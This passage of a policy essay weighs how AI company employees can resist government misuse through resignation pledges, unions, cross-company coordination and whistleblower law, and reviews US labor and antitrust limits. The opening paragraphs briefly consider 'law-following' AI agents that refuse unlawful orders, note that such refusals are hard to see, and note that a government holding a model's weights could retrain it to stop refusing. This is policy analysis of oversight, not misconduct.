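These choices would have mattered in the earlier confrontations. In 2004 Goldsmith accepted that the president's view of the law bound the executive branch, and an AI agent built on that principle would have continued the disputed surveillance. In 2021 an agent might have refused to draft Clark's false letter but would have had no legal reason to object to his appointment. An agent also might not refuse to analyze the commercial data on Americans that worried Anthropic, since the government can buy that data legally.

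An agent's refusal is also easier to hide than a resignation. Congress and the public may never learn of it unless someone outside the chain of command can read the agent's records. If the government has the model's weights, it can try to train the agent to stop refusing. So law-following agents would be most useful against plainly criminal orders, and much less useful in the disputed cases where officials have usually threatened to resign.

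### Making a threat stronger

Staff could commit before a dispute begins, for example by signing a pledge to resign if their company takes a specified step. A lawyer could keep the signatures secret until enough people had signed, which would protect the first signers and prevent a short list from discouraging others. The step has to be one that employees can observe. They may never learn how a customer uses a model for classified work, so a pledge to resign if the company signs a contract without certain limits would be better than one that depends on detecting the misuse itself.

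Another approach is to win a contractual right to refuse particular work, which DeepMind's British staff are seeking through two unions. On November 12, 2026, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to order a ballot on recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. Google says it has acted in good faith. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the vote would cover 1,200 people in London, although WIRED gave a figure of about 1,000. Even if the unions win, British law would normally require Google to bargain with them only over pay, hours and holidays, so the company could decline to discuss a right to refuse work.

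A right to refuse a task would let objectors keep their salaries and stay in the company, where they could go on arguing. One person's refusal would accomplish little, because a manager could reassign the task. But if people could refuse without penalty, many more might do it, and if nearly everyone on a specialized team refused, the work would stop.

Coordination across companies is the only one of these measures that addresses the risk of the government turning to a competing supplier. Staff at several developers could promise not to take over work that a rival's employees had refused, which would be a smaller sacrifice than if they all threatened to resign. The promise would still need enough support at each company to leave the government without a capable team.

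Legal protection for employees who talk to legislators would make it harder for a company to accept the resignations and carry on. Federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who tell a member of Congress about lawbreaking or abuse of authority related to a defense contract, with an exception for some intelligence work. California protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, was meant to protect AI workers more broadly, including when they go to Congress. Legislators can also demand information. Turner apparently wrote in the discussion of his essay that the New York City Council had subpoenaed him and that he had revealed more as a result.

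### What US law allows

Most American employees can resign whenever they like, alone or together. The legal risk comes earlier, when they are organizing and their employer can still fire them.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection," whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a company had illegally fired seven machinists for walking out of a freezing workshop. But the action must concern the workers' interests as employees. A joint threat over unsafe working conditions or punishment for speaking up would probably qualify. A threat over whether the Pentagon may use a model for surveillance might not, because it concerns the company's choice of customer. Staff could strengthen their claim to protection by asking for a right to refuse the work, which is more clearly a condition of employment.

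In the United States, legal protection also depends on the form of protest. An employer cannot fire workers for a lawful strike, though it can often hire permanent replacements. Workers who secretly slow down while drawing full pay generally have no protection, so the "research strikes" that DeepMind's staff discussed would be risky there.

The National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help set company policy. An AI company can therefore usually fire an executive or a research leader for organizing a group threat to resign. These are often the hardest people to replace. A senior researcher without such powers may still be protected, whatever her job title.

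Antitrust law is less of an obstacle for employees than for their companies. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labor is not an article of commerce, and courts have long exempted workers who combine to pursue their own interests. Employees at several AI developers would probably be safe if each promised to leave their own job. Companies that agree with one another to refuse a customer could be accused of organizing an illegal boycott, and executives who join a staff pledge may make it harder to distinguish from an agreement between companies. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against private lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The labor exemption did not cover them because they ran their own practices.

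Unions also face legal limits on boycotts. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American longshoremen refused to handle Soviet cargo. The Supreme Court decided in 1982 that federal law generally prevented judges from ordering them back to work. But it also decided that the union's refusal was an illegal boycott, despite its political motive, because it hurt companies that had no part in the dispute. An AI union that tried to cut off another company's customer could violate the same rule.

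### Whether private employees have a mandate

AI employees have sworn no oath to the Constitution, and no voter or legislature has asked them to restrain the government. Executives can point to a legal duty, because O'Keefe and colleagues note that directors who intentionally cause a company to break the law breach their obligations to it. Neither group can claim to speak for the public. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to align AI with laws instead of developers' own values partly because developers are such a narrow slice of the population, as are their employees.

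The president has a weaker claim to obedience from private employees than from his own officials. Article II gives him authority over the executive branch, and an engineer at Google is not part of it. She doesn't need a mandate to stop working on something she thinks is wrong, just as a company doesn't need one to turn down a customer.

A resignation threat is harder to justify when staff want to stop everyone from doing the work. If employees of every capable developer agreed to deny the government a technology, a few thousand well-paid people would be making a decision that normally belongs to elected officials. They might also have mixed motives, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, because many own shares in companies that gain or lose from the outcome.

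A threat to resign raises less of a democratic problem at a company than in government, because the chief executive is as unelected as the employees. When the danger extends to people outside the company, staff may be the only ones who know enough to object. But that is a reason to inform regulators and legislators as well, because employees can misjudge or exaggerate the risk.

Like officials, staff can more easily justify threatening to resign when they ask for a delay until someone with public authority can decide. For example, the government's use of commercial data to profile Americans may be legal now, but Congress could forbid it. Employees could threaten to leave unless their company keeps its models out of that work until Congress has voted. If Congress then allowed it, those who still objected could resign, but they would have a much weaker case for trying to stop their colleagues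 from doing the work.
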